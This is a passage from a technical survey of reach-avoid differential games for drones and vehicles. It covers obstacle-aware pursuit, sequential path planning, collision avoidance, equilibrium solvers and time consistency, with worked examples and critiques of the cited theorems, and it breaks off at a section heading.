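Obstacles complicate the geometry because the fastest routes bend around corners. *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles* (Yan, Mi and colleagues, 2024) gives three tests, each sufficient to show that a group of defenders wins. The first covers an attacker that the defenders can catch before any obstacle comes into play. The second applies when the defenders can see the whole target region, in which case a group never needs more than two members. In the third, a defender without such a view first travels around the obstacles to a place that has one. If none of the tests succeeds for an attacker, the defenders may still be able to stop it, so the method again gives a lower bound. New assignments during the game can raise this bound.

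Inertia is a bigger problem for the geometric approach. Under simple motion, a player who reaches a point early can wait there, but a player with limited acceleration may overshoot it. For example, a drone flying at its top speed of 10 metres per second, with a thrust of 5 metres per second squared and a drag of 0.5 times its speed, can be at a point 4 metres ahead at any time between 0.40 and 0.53 seconds from now. It then passes the point and, even with full braking, cannot return until 2.39 seconds from now.

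Lyu, Deng and colleagues work out the consequences for one attacker and one defender in *Reach-avoid games for players with damped double integrator dynamics* (2025). They prove that a player can reach any given point by one, two or three strategies that use full thrust in a constant direction. In the example, the drone can thrust forward, brake as it passes, or brake and come back. The region an attacker controls therefore depends on these time windows as well as on who can arrive first. Lyu and colleagues show that their strategies satisfy a necessary condition for optimality, which is weaker than proving them optimal.

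### Splitting a drone chase by height

Drones have inertia and move in three dimensions. A full model of one quadrotor has 12 variables, so a chase between two has 24. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (Bui, Monckton and Chen, 2025) reduces these to nine by keeping the defender's position and velocity but only the attacker's position. The attacker in this model can therefore change velocity instantly. This overstates its agility, so the assumption is cautious for the defender.

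They then split the nine-variable game into a horizontal game with six variables and a vertical game with three. The split requires the target and obstacles to extend to every height, like walls and columns. It also requires separate limits on horizontal and vertical speeds, and a capture region that is a cylinder instead of a sphere.

The defender has to be close to the attacker horizontally and in height at the same time, so winning both games is not enough. It might reach the attacker's height and then overshoot before it gets close horizontally. Bui, Monckton and Chen therefore set a stricter goal in each game, requiring the defender to reach a state from which it can stay within the capture distance from then on. They prove that the defender wins the original game if it can do this in both small games and can match the attacker's height before the attacker could reach the target by its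 fastest route. The defender can maintain whichever goal it achieves first while it achieves the other.

The stricter goal makes the split approximate, so it identifies only part of the true winning region. The experiments show how limiting this can be. The defender's horizontal top speed was 6 metres per second and the attacker's was 3, yet the defender could guarantee staying within 3 metres horizontally for only 2.5 seconds. With obstacles added, it could not guarantee this from any state. To get a usable result, Bui, Monckton and Chen made the defender respond faster and cut the attacker's speed to 2 metres per second.

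Solving the horizontal game for 22 seconds of play took three hours. Its grid had only seven or eight points for each component of the defender's velocity, spaced about 2 metres per second apart. The proof assumes exact solutions of the two small games, and errors from such a coarse grid could invalidate the guarantee near the edge of the winning region. In a more detailed physics simulation, the defender caught an attacker that climbed steadily at 2 metres per second, though the defender had perfect information about both drones.

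### Planning in order of priority

Delivery drones over a city each have their own target and need to stay out of each other's way, but they are not trying to stop one another. In *Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems*, Chen, Fisac and colleagues (2014) put such vehicles in a fixed order of priority. The first vehicle plans its path as if it were alone, and each later vehicle treats all those before it as obstacles whose movements are known in advance.

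Each vehicle's problem then has moving obstacles but no opponent, and the grid algorithm can handle moving obstacles without an extra variable for time. Three vehicles, each with three variables, need three three-dimensional grids instead of one nine-dimensional grid. With 51 points per axis, that means about 400,000 states in total instead of $2.3 \times 10^{15}$. The number of grids grows linearly with the number of vehicles.

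Chen, Fisac and colleagues tested the method on four simulated vehicles with a speed of 1 and a limited turning rate. They computed the latest time each vehicle could leave and still meet its deadline. The vehicle with the lowest priority had to arrive by time 0.6, and its trip took about 1.75 units of time, almost exactly as long as a straight line would take. But it had to leave at −1.44, and it arrived at 0.31. If it had left later, the other vehicles would have blocked it and made it miss the deadline.

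Apart from grid error, each vehicle's result is exact for the given order and the paths already planned. No vehicle could do better by changing only its own path, because the vehicles after it already stay out of its way. The order can still rule out good solutions. If the first vehicle's best path uses a one-lane bridge, the second may have to wait and miss its deadline, even though the first had time to let it pass. A different order might solve this, but ten vehicles can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

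### When a vehicle leaves its path

The guarantee assumes that every vehicle follows its plan exactly, and small deviations can break it. Suppose two drones cross at right angles, each flying at 10 metres per second, and must stay at least 5 metres apart. If the second reaches the crossing point $s$ seconds after the first, the smallest distance between them is $7.07s$ metres. In the fastest safe plan, $s$ is 0.71 seconds and the smallest distance is 5 metres. If a headwind then delays the first drone by 0.3 seconds, the smallest distance falls to 2.9 metres. A delay of 0.71 seconds causes a collision.

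*Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (2016) handles disturbances by having each vehicle plan around every state that the vehicles before it could be in. If wind can push each of the two drones up to 2 metres from its planned position, they should plan to stay 9 metres apart, which means a gap of 1.27 seconds at the crossing. Chen, Bansal and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder*, describe this as reserving space and time. Each vehicle reserves a moving region that it can stay inside despite the disturbances, and later vehicles plan around that region. The computation still grows linearly with the number of vehicles, but later vehicles have less room.

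Reservations don't bind an intruder that enters the airspace, perhaps to cause a collision. Allowing for one intruder makes the computation grow with the square of the number of vehicles. In earlier versions, an intruder could also force every vehicle to replan. *Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder* (Bansal, Chen and Tomlin, 2017) limits replanning to a fixed number of vehicles, regardless of the total. The designer chooses that number according to the computing power available during flight.

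The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes simulations of the method over San Francisco with different wind speeds and drone densities. The drones formed lanes without being programmed to, because they had to allow for the wind and meet their arrival times.

### Avoiding collisions pair by pair

Vehicles without reservations can avoid collisions by using solutions to two-vehicle games, such as Mitchell and colleagues' three-variable game between identical vehicles. Each solution shows whether one vehicle can still avoid the other, and how. This method can fail when a vehicle is in conflict with two others at once, because the best manoeuvre to avoid one may steer it into the other.

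Chen, Shih and Tomlin, in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, use an integer program to decide which vehicle avoids which. The program assigns each vehicle at most one other to avoid, and makes at most one vehicle in each pair responsible. One responsible vehicle is enough for a pair because its manoeuvre works even if the other vehicle ignores it, which leaves the other free to avoid a third.

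The program gives each possible assignment a score and picks the combination with the highest total. When three vehicles are all in conflict, these are the scores:

| Assignment | Score | Opposite assignment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 avoids 2 | 36 | 2 avoids 1 | 4 |
| 2 avoids 3 | 25 | 3 avoids 2 | 1 |
| 3 avoids 1 | 16 | 1 avoids 3 | 9 |

The best combination is the cycle on the left, with a total of 77. Chen, Shih and Tomlin prove that if each vehicle in this cycle can avoid the next one at the start, no two vehicles ever come too close. The fixed scores also stop the vehicles from swapping roles. While vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, they may reach a state where vehicle 2 alone could no longer prevent a collision, so vehicle 1 must remain responsible.

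The proof doesn't extend to more than three vehicles. Three vehicles form three pairs, so each can take responsibility for one, but four vehicles form six pairs and can take responsibility for only four. In simulations with eight vehicles, the integer program performed better than a rule by which each vehicle avoids the one that threatens it most, but it didn't guarantee safety. The method also doesn't guarantee that vehicles reach their targets, although all of them did in the simulations.

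## Equilibria among agents with different targets

The usual goal is to find a Nash equilibrium when agents are neither on opposing teams nor ranked by priority, as with two cars that meet at a junction without signs or lights.

If $N$ agents start from a given joint state and follow strategies $\gamma^1, \dots, \gamma^N$, the result is one trajectory and one reach-avoid objective $J^i$ for each agent. The strategies $\gamma^{1*}, \dots, \gamma^{N*}$ form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every strategy $\gamma^i$ it could use instead,

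$$J^i(\gamma^{i*}, \gamma^{-i*}) \le J^i(\gamma^i, \gamma^{-i*}),$$

where $\gamma^{-i*}$ stands for the equilibrium strategies of all the other agents. Everyone succeeds only if every $J^i$ is also at most 0.

In a feedback equilibrium, all the agents use feedback strategies, so the others react when one agent deviates. Their reactions affect which deviations benefit that agent. For example, if driver B brakes whenever there is a car in the junction, driver A may gain by cutting in. If B has instead fixed all its actions in advance, cutting in causes a crash, so A has no reason to try it.

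Anthony and colleagues define a local equilibrium by requiring the inequality to hold only within a neighbourhood of each agent's strategy. In an approximate equilibrium, an agent may gain by deviating, but by no more than a tolerance $\delta$. This tolerance has to be small compared with the margins, because with $\delta = 0.2$ an agent may fail with an objective of 0.1 when another strategy would have succeeded with −0.1.

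### A crossing game

In the earlier example of two drivers at a junction, cars A and B must each go or wait. The table gives numerical values for A's objective, then B's.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 1, 1 | −1, −0.5 |
| **A waits** | −0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

An objective of 1 means a collision, and 0.5 means that time ran out. If only one car goes, the car that waits succeeds with the smaller margin.

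"A goes, B waits" is a Nash equilibrium because A would worsen its objective from −1 to 0.5 by waiting, and B would worsen its objective from −0.5 to 1 by going. "B goes, A waits" is an equilibrium for the same reasons. But the worst result of going is 1 and the worst result of waiting is 0.5, so the best value either car can guarantee is 0.5, which is a failure. Waiting is therefore the cautious option, and if both cars choose it, both fail.

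If both drivers know that A goes first, for example because of a priority sign, neither has a reason to break the arrangement. An equilibrium guarantees that such an agreement would hold, but not that the drivers have one. Without an agreement, they may still collide or stall.

A better objective also doesn't mean more protection from the other driver's mistakes. In the equilibrium where A goes first, A has the larger margin, but its objective rises from −1 to 1 if B goes by mistake, while B's rises only from −0.5 to 0.5 if A waits by mistake.

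The game has one more equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability one half. Going then gives an expected objective of $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0$, and waiting gives $\tfrac12(-0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0$, so neither car gains by changing its probability. An objective of 0 counts as success for a single trajectory, but here it is an average over outcomes in which the cars collide a quarter of the time and stall another quarter.

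In a zero-sum game, each starting state has a single value, but in the crossing game A's objective is −1, −0.5 or 0, depending on the equilibrium. A table of values therefore means little unless the reader knows which equilibrium it describes.

### A sequence of simpler games

Finding a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable when several vehicles move continuously. Linear-quadratic games are an exception. In these games the next state depends linearly on the present state and the actions, and each agent's cost is a sum over time of quadratic functions. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, replace a harder game with a sequence of linear-quadratic ones. Starting from a guess at everyone's strategies, the method repeats five steps:

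1. Simulate the game with the current strategies, which gives a trajectory of states $\hat x_t$ and actions $\hat u^i_t$.
2. Approximate the dynamics near this trajectory by a linear rule for small deviations, $\delta x_{t+1} \approx A_t\,\delta x_t + \sum_i B^i_t\,\delta u^i_t$.
3. Approximate each agent's cost near the trajectory by a quadratic function.
4. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game.
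5. Move every agent's strategy a small way towards that solution.

Step 4 works backward from the deadline. At each moment, the cost of the rest of the game is a quadratic function of the state, with a different function for each agent. Setting the derivative of an agent's cost with respect to its own action to zero gives a linear equation that also contains the other agents' actions, so the equations are solved together. The solution gives each agent's action as a function of the state and a new quadratic cost for the moment before. The formulas for updating the costs are called the coupled Riccati equations.

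A single step with two agents shows the principle. They push a cart at position $x$ by $u^1$ and $u^2$, which takes it to $x + u^1 + u^2$. Agent 1 wants the cart at 1, so its cost is $(x + u^1 + u^2 - 1)^2 + (u^1)^2$. Agent 2 wants it at −1 and has the corresponding cost. The two derivatives are zero when

$$2u^1 + u^2 = 1 - x, \qquad u^1 + 2u^2 = -1 - x,$$

so $u^1 = 1 - x/3$ and $u^2 = -1 - x/3$. From $x = 0$ the agents push against each other, the cart stays where it is, and each has a cost of 2. If neither had pushed, each would have had a cost of only 1. The equilibrium is worse for both, but neither can improve on it alone.

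The new strategy in step 5 has the form

$$u^i_t = \hat u^i_t - P^i_t\,\delta x_t - \eta\,\alpha^i_t.$$

The matrix $P^i_t$ determines how the agent reacts to deviations, $\alpha^i_t$ is the change of plan from the linear-quadratic solution, and $\eta$ is the step size. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the full change, $\eta = 1$, often makes the method diverge, because the new trajectory lies too far from the old one for the approximations to hold. A small fixed step, such as 0.01, usually works. With one agent, the solver could choose the step by checking that the cost falls. That test doesn't work in a game, because a step that lowers one agent's cost may raise another's.

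The computing time per iteration grows with the cube of the number of agents and the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially. For two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection, with 14 state variables in total, the method converged in under a quarter of a second on a laptop.

### The pinch point

The method needs costs that add up over time, but safety depends on the worst moment. Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin reconcile the two by noting that only one moment matters near any given trajectory. If an agent's failure margin $g^i$ peaks at time $t'$, small changes to the state at other times leave its objective unchanged. The quadratic approximation is therefore

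$$J^i \approx g^i(\hat x_{t'}) + q^\top h + \tfrac12\, h^\top Q\, h,$$

where $h$ is the deviation of the state at $t'$, and $q$ and $Q$ contain the first and second derivatives of the margin there. This is a sum over time in which every state term but one is zero, so the iterative method can use it. The single moment is the pinch point.

Anthony and colleagues extended the method to agents that also have targets. Their solver runs the backward recursion for $J(t)$ and records each time at which $J(t)$ equals the target margin or the failure margin, overwriting the previous record. The final record identifies the pinch point. In the five-step trajectory used earlier to illustrate the objective, the pinch point is the target margin of −1 at $t = 2$. The solver then tries to move the agent deeper into its target at that time. An agent has nothing to optimise after its pinch point, which is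 a problem if it then drifts into danger.

The approximation assumes that a single moment determines the objective. Suppose the solver improves the target margin at $t = 2$ from −1 to −2.5 and changes nothing else. The failure margin is −2 at both $t = 1$ and $t = 2$, so the objective becomes −2 and the two moments tie for the pinch point. Ties are likely at good solutions, since improving the worst moment eventually brings it level with another. Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin exclude ties as degenerate cases.

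They also add a small control cost, $\tfrac12\varepsilon\|u^i_t\|^2$, to the margin at each moment, because the formulas for linear-quadratic games require each agent's cost to depend on its own action and the original objective depends only on states. They prove that if an equilibrium exists for every positive $\varepsilon$, and these equilibria approach a limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, then the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

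The example of the two agents and the cart shows why the limit has to be assumed. If the control cost is $\varepsilon (u^i)^2$ instead of $(u^i)^2$, the agents push with strengths $1/\varepsilon$ and $-1/\varepsilon$ from $x = 0$, so each pushes with strength 100 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With no control cost, there is no equilibrium. Real vehicles have limited steering and acceleration, but the method leaves these limits out. A very small $\varepsilon$ also makes the equations in step 4 nearly singular, so rounding errors can make the solution inaccurate.

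Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin tested the method on three cars that had to keep their distance from one another for 2 seconds. The joint state had 15 variables, far too many for a grid. The cars swerved more sharply as $\varepsilon$ decreased, and the solver found each solution in under 1 second. No earlier method for such games was available for comparison, so the test shows that the solver is fast and produces plausible behaviour, but not how close its solutions were to an equilibrium. The test also involved little conflict, because the cars had no targets and all benefited from more space, so the order in which they went didn't matter.

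### What the solution depends on

One can easily confirm that all the agents succeed on the computed trajectory by simulating it with the full dynamics and calculating each $J^i$. It is harder to check that no agent gains by deviating. One can search for a better strategy for one agent while holding the other agents' strategies fixed. Finding one disproves the equilibrium, but a local search can miss a better strategy that exists.

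A game with finitely many states and actions always has an equilibrium if it has a deadline and agents may choose at random. Without a deadline, an equilibrium may not exist. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) illustrates this with a game called Hide-or-run. In the usual version, a runner hides from an opponent who has a single snowball. In each round, the runner stays or runs home while the opponent throws or waits. The runner loses only by running in the same round as the throw or by never getting home. Running with a probability of 1% in each round succeeds at least 99% of the time, and lowering that probability to 0.1% raises the success rate to at least 99.9%. No strategy guarantees a 100% success rate, which an exact equilibrium would require. Approximate equilibria exist for any tolerance above zero.

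For continuous games, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin assume that an equilibrium exists. Even then, the iterative method may not converge, and if it does, the result may not be a local equilibrium. It is an equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic approximation, which leaves out some of the ways agents' actions affect one another's costs.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined convergence in a game where three people swap places in a narrow hallway and try to stay a metre apart. They started the solver from 500 random guesses. It failed to converge from 6 of them, and from 5 others it converged to solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other. Nearly all the other solutions followed one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. The initial guess therefore determines which equilibrium the solver finds, although it is unrelated to what the people want or expect.

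With a single agent, a local solution is at least conservative. If it achieves an objective of at most 0, the best strategy does too, so the starting state is in the winning set. Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin draw this conclusion correctly, although their formula reverses the inclusion between the computed and true winning sets. The argument fails when there is an opponent, because a local search may miss the opponent's most damaging manoeuvre.

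The solver also needs every agent's objective as an input. In a laboratory test, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had a small wheeled robot cross a room with two people in it. The robot solved a new game every quarter of a second, each in under 50 milliseconds. The game modelled the people as walking at constant speed towards known places and helping to keep a metre of distance. When one person turned sharply, the next solution accounted for the turn. But Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge that a robot whose plan relies on people helping to avoid a collision may be less cautious than one that plans without game theory.

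One computer calculates all the strategies. Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin envision it on board a single car, which follows its own strategy and uses the others to predict what the other cars will do. If every car has its own solver and each solver starts from a different guess, two solvers may find different equilibria and their cars may collide, as in the crossing game.

### Letting one agent commit first

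Fixing the order of play can remove this ambiguity. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it and responds in its own interest. If A leads in the crossing game, it knows that B will wait if A goes and go if A waits, so A goes and both succeed.

The cars still have to agree on who leads. The driving controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a binary input that sets the car as leader or follower. If two cars with this controller were both set to "leader", both would go. If both were set to "follower", both would wait because each would expect the other to go.

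A follower may also have several equally good responses that affect the leader differently. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) describes two conventions for such ties. The optimistic convention assumes that the follower picks the best of these responses for the leader, and the pessimistic one assumes that it picks the worst. The driving controller uses the optimistic convention.

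Ties are common with reach-avoid objectives, because actions that don't affect the pinch point don't affect the objective. For instance, a pedestrian who has reached the far pavement gets the same score for staying there as for stepping back in front of the leader's car. A safety certificate should therefore use the pessimistic convention. *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (2025) does this for agents whose goals are formulas about what must happen and when. The leader's plan must satisfy its own formula under every best response of the follower. This guarantee is weaker than one that holds for any follower behaviour, because it assumes the leader knows the follower's goal and the follower pursues it.

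The problem disappears in a zero-sum game. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) studies a defender who commits first and an attacker who responds, and notes that all the attacker's best responses give the same payoff.

Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025), in *When the Correct Model Fails*, consider a leader that doesn't know the follower's intention and receives better information partway through the game, after which both agents choose new strategies. They prove that a leader with a wrong initial model can do better over the whole game than one that had the correct model from the start. In simulated collision-avoidance games, this happened in a non-trivial share of cases. A good outcome for the leader is therefore not evidence that its model of the follower is right.

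### Games with a common measure of progress

In a potential game, a single function, the potential, falls whenever an agent improves its own objective by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The crossing game is a potential game, with a potential of 0 when both cars go or both wait and −1.5 when only one goes. When one car changes its strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that car's objective.

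Agents in a finite potential game can find an equilibrium by taking turns to choose their best response, because the potential falls with each improvement and can't do so forever. If both cars in the crossing game plan to go and A revises its plan first, A decides to wait and the search ends. The agents have to take turns, because if both cars revise at once, they both switch to waiting, then back to going, and so on without end.

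Li and Vinod (2024), in *Markov Potential Game with Final-Time Reach-Avoid Objectives*, turn a reach-avoid task into a potential game by giving all the agents the same objective, which is to maximise the probability that every agent is at its target at the deadline and none have collided. Each agent's strategy depends only on its own position and the time, so the agents don't need to communicate during the game.

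In one set of simulations, three agents crossed a grid of 40 squares in 15 steps, with some randomness in their movements. When each took its shortest path, the probability of a collision averaged about 50%. It fell as the agents took turns adjusting, and levelled off after five to ten adjustments.

Optimizing the agents' strategies in turn finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. Suppose two cars are about to collide at one junction and two others at another. Whatever a single car does, at least one pair still collides, so the probability that everyone succeeds remains zero. Every strategy is then a best response, and the search can stop at an equilibrium in which failure is certain. If each car maximized only its own probability of success, it would have a reason to wait.

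Each agent's strategy depends only on its own position, but computing the strategies requires the joint state. Li and Vinod report average computing times of 0.72 seconds for two agents, 55 seconds for three and 1,660 seconds for four.

### Learned values for general-sum games

A neural network can store an approximate value function for each agent without a grid. *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) trained networks for games with two cars on a narrow road, two cars changing lanes, and two drones. The networks had 9 inputs for the state and time in the car games, and 13 in the drone game. Further inputs described the agents' types, which determined how much distance they needed, so one network could cover many versions of a game.

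The training combined examples of equilibrium trajectories with a penalty for violating the differential equations that the value functions should satisfy. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (2023) had used the same combination. Zhang and colleagues compared it with training on examples alone, with the same computing time, 24 to 33 hours per game. They tested both on starting states from which the equilibrium trajectories had no collisions. The combined training led to fewer collisions, but errors in the networks still caused some.

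These networks compute a cost summed over time, with a penalty of up to 10,000 for being too close, rather than a reach-avoid objective. Their training examples depend on which equilibrium a separate solver finds, and Zhang and colleagues note that this solver can have trouble converging when a game has several equilibria. If the examples were inconsistent, with A going first in half of those for the crossing game and B going first in the other half, a network might learn a value of −0.75 for each car, which is wrong for both equilibria.

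### Model checking of finite games

A model checker calculates the probability that a finite model meets a requirement, using all the model's states instead of sampled simulations. PRISM-games is a model checker for games in which agents act at the same time and chance affects the result. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends it to games whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. Strategies must then remain in equilibrium for every probability in those intervals.

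One example is a reach-avoid game in which two robots cross a grid. Each tries to reach its goal before a deadline without crashing. The program looks for the equilibrium with the highest sum of the two success probabilities, which can be at most 2. The table compares exactly known probabilities with probabilities that may be off by 0.01 in either direction.

| Grid | Deadline | States | Time, exact | Time, uncertain | Total, exact | Total, uncertain |
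|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 steps | 226 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 steps | 3,970 | 1.03 s | 55 s | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 12 × 12 | 12 steps | 20,450 | 8.6 s | 2,896 s | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The result is an equilibrium from every state of the model, and the program gives its probability of success. But the sum of the agents' probabilities doesn't show how likely each agent is to succeed. A total of 1.50 could mean that each robot succeeds three-quarters of the time, or that one always succeeds and the other does so half the time. Choosing the highest total also doesn't always determine which equilibrium to use, because some equilibria tie, as in the crossing game, where the total is the same whichever car goes first.

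Uncertain probabilities make general-sum games much harder to solve. With a limit of two hours per game, He and Parker could check zero-sum games with over 2 million states, but general-sum games with only up to about 400,000. An equilibrium that holds for all the permitted probabilities may not exist, even if each exact set of probabilities has one. For general-sum tasks without a deadline, He and Parker assume that every agent eventually reaches its target whatever strategies the agents use. This excludes a junction where two cars could wait for each other forever.

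If the probabilities are unknown, the program can estimate them by playing the game. The method in He and Parker's paper on learning returns either an approximate equilibrium or a certificate that no exact one exists. The certificate is correct with high probability, but the method may return an approximate equilibrium even when no exact one exists. During learning, a single program controls both agents, which is possible in a simulator but not when one of the agents is a stranger's car.

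## Plans that stay optimal after a deviation

The iterative solver for general-sum games computes strategies around one predicted trajectory. Real vehicles soon leave that trajectory because tyres slip, the wind changes or another driver brakes late. The strategies still give an action for every state, but that action may be poor. Anthony and colleagues designed their reach-avoid solver mainly to deal with this problem.

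### Weak and strong time consistency

A strategy is time-consistent if it remains optimal for the rest of the game when the game is restarted part-way. Let $J_s(x,\gamma)$ be the reach-avoid objective that counts only the moments from time $s$ onward, when the joint state at $s$ is $x$ and the agent follows strategy $\gamma$. An optimal strategy $\gamma^*$ is weakly time-consistent if, for every time $s$ and every other strategy $\gamma$,

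$$J_s(x_s^*, \gamma^*) \le J_s(x_s^*, \gamma),$$

where $x_s^*$ is the state that $\gamma^*$ itself leads to. The strategy is strongly time-consistent if the same inequality holds from every state at time $s$, including states that the agent could reach only by mistake. With several agents, "optimal" means that the strategies form an equilibrium of the restarted game.

Suppose car B's strategy in the crossing game is to drive through the junction at full speed, even if car A is already in it. A's best response is to wait, and as long as A waits, B has no reason to change its strategy. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, which is weakly time-consistent. But if A rolls into the junction by mistake, B's strategy causes a crash that braking might have prevented, so the equilibrium is not strongly time-consistent. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if its strategies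 remain in equilibrium in every possible continuation. *On the Volatility of Optimal Control Policies* (2020) points out that strong time consistency implies subgame perfection, but weak time consistency does not.

Economists worked on these questions long before roboticists did. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (Hungerländer, 2008) takes the weak and strong definitions from a 1989 paper by Başar and traces interest in the subject to a 1977 paper by Kydland and Prescott. In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once people have built houses there anyway, paying for defences is the better policy, so the government gains by breaking its plan. Reach-avoid objectives pose a different problem, because the agent often has nothing to gain or lose from its later actions.

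Even strong time consistency covers only past deviations, because it assumes that everyone follows the equilibrium strategies again from time $s$ onward. It therefore covers a pedestrian who has stopped in the road by mistake, but not one who keeps behaving unpredictably.

### Why later actions stop counting

If an agent's cost adds up over time, its total is the cost so far plus the cost still to come. Nobody can change the cost so far, so a plan that minimises the total also minimises the cost still to come. A single agent's optimal plan is therefore always weakly time-consistent.

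A reach-avoid objective doesn't have this property. In the five-step trajectory used earlier, the agent reaches its target at $t = 2$ and fails at $t = 4$. Putting the margins for the first three moments into the backward recursion gives

$$J(0) = \max\{-2,\ \min\{-1,\ J(3)\}\}.$$

Events from $t = 3$ onward can change the score only if $J(3)$ falls below −1. Here $J(3)$ is 1, and $J(0)$ would still be −1 if $J(3)$ improved to 0 or worsened to 10.

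An early failure has the same effect. If a car clips a kerb with a failure margin of 0.5, its score can't fall below 0.5 after that. Hitting a second obstacle with a margin of 0.4 on the way to the target doesn't change the score, so the car has no reason to steer around it.

This indifference leads to bad driving under the pinch-point method. After the pinch point only the small control cost is left, so the best action is to do nothing. In Anthony and colleagues' counterexample, a car avoids an obstacle, passes through its target and then coasts, although with enough time left it could turn around and enter the target again. Doing so would lower the score of the restarted game, so the plan isn't even weakly time-consistent. Anthony and colleagues say the same of Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin's method, which handles only reaching or only avoiding. They add that all trajectories that reach the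 target without failing have the same score. This isn't quite right with signed distance, since going deeper into the target lowers the score, but the counterexample doesn't depend on this claim.

An agent can be time-consistent without worsening its overall score. By the recursion, lowering $J(t+1)$ never raises $J(t)$, so a single agent can always choose the action that leads to the lowest $J(t+1)$, even when this no longer affects its overall score. An agent that does this using an exact table of values has a strongly time-consistent strategy. The pinch-point method lacks a rule for choosing among actions that are equally good for the original objective.

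### Recording every critical moment

Anthony and colleagues' second solver supplies such a rule without a grid. It uses the same iterative linear-quadratic method but changes the backward pass:

1. Simulate the current strategies and run the recursion for $J(t)$ backward from the deadline, separately for each agent.
2. Whenever $J(t)$ equals the target margin or the failure margin at $t$, record that time and that margin. Keep all the earlier records, which the pinch-point method would overwrite.
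3. Go backward through the linear-quadratic game. At each time, compute everybody's strategies from the cost-to-go, which is the quadratic cost of the rest of the game.
4. If the time is on an agent's record, reset that agent's cost-to-go to a quadratic approximation of the recorded margin and discard everything later. Otherwise, update it with the usual Riccati equations.

The solver always records the deadline, because no later arrival can count. In the five-step trajectory, $J(4) = l(4) = 3$, $J(3) = l(3) = 1$ and $J(2) = l(2) = -1$, so the solver records $t = 4$, 3 and 2. At $t = 1$ and $t = 0$, the value of −1 comes from $t = 2$, and the solver records nothing. The table shows which margin each action is meant to improve.

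| Action taken at | Pinch-point method | Time-consistent method |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | $l(2)$ | $l(2)$ |
| $t = 1$ | $l(2)$ | $l(2)$ |
| $t = 2$ | none | $l(3)$ |
| $t = 3$ | none | $l(4)$ |

If a gust of wind leaves the agent half a metre short of the target at $t = 2$, the agent coasts for the rest of the game and fails under the pinch-point plan, whereas under the time-consistent plan it keeps steering towards the target and may still arrive at $t = 3$ or $t = 4$.

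The new plan restores safety less directly. At $t = 4$ the agent is 1 metre inside the failure set, but it is also 3 metres from its target, and the larger number determines $J(4)$. The action at $t = 3$ therefore steers towards the target rather than out of the failure set. This helps if the target lies away from the obstacle. Otherwise the solver steers the agent out of the failure set only in a later iteration, once the target margin has fallen below the failure margin.

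The reset also means that the actions at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ are chosen without regard to anything after $t = 2$. A car may reach its target too fast to stop before a wall behind the target. The later actions are then the best available from that state, but they may not prevent a collision.

The extra records add almost nothing to the computing time per iteration.

### What the theorem assumes

Anthony and colleagues prove that their solver's strategies are *locally* strongly time-consistent, on the condition that these strategies are already a local feedback Nash equilibrium. Their definition of the local property requires that for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$,

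$$J_s(\tilde x, \gamma^*) \le J_s(\tilde x, \gamma) + \varepsilon$$

for every time $s$, every state $\tilde x$ close enough to the planned state at that time, and every strategy $\gamma$ close enough to $\gamma^*$.

The proof starts from the known result that feedback equilibria of linear-quadratic games are strongly time-consistent, and this result applies to the solver's final approximate game. For the real game, the proof uses the condition that no agent can improve its remaining objective by slightly changing its strategy at any time along the planned trajectory. Small changes in the state change the objectives only slightly, so this condition nearly holds from neighbouring states too.

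The theorem's premise therefore already contains most of its conclusion. The paper defines a local equilibrium using only the objective from the start, $J_0$, and a pinch-point plan can satisfy that definition. But the proof needs the same inequality for every $J_s$, which is close to assuming weak time consistency in order to prove strong time consistency. The theorem also doesn't show that the solver converges to such an equilibrium, though the earlier iterative methods don't guarantee this either.

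The printed definition is also flawed because it lets the neighbourhood of strategies depend on $\varepsilon$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, one can make this neighbourhood so small that every strategy in it has an objective within $\varepsilon$ of that of $\gamma^*$. Every strategy then satisfies the definition, including the pinch-point plan that coasts away from its target. The definition becomes meaningful if one fixes the neighbourhood of strategies first and chooses only the neighbourhood of states according to $\varepsilon$. The proof supports this corrected version, so the error is easy to fix.

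Even then, the theorem does not specify how far a vehicle can stray before the guarantee fails, which could be a metre or a millimetre.

### The test from 100 random starts

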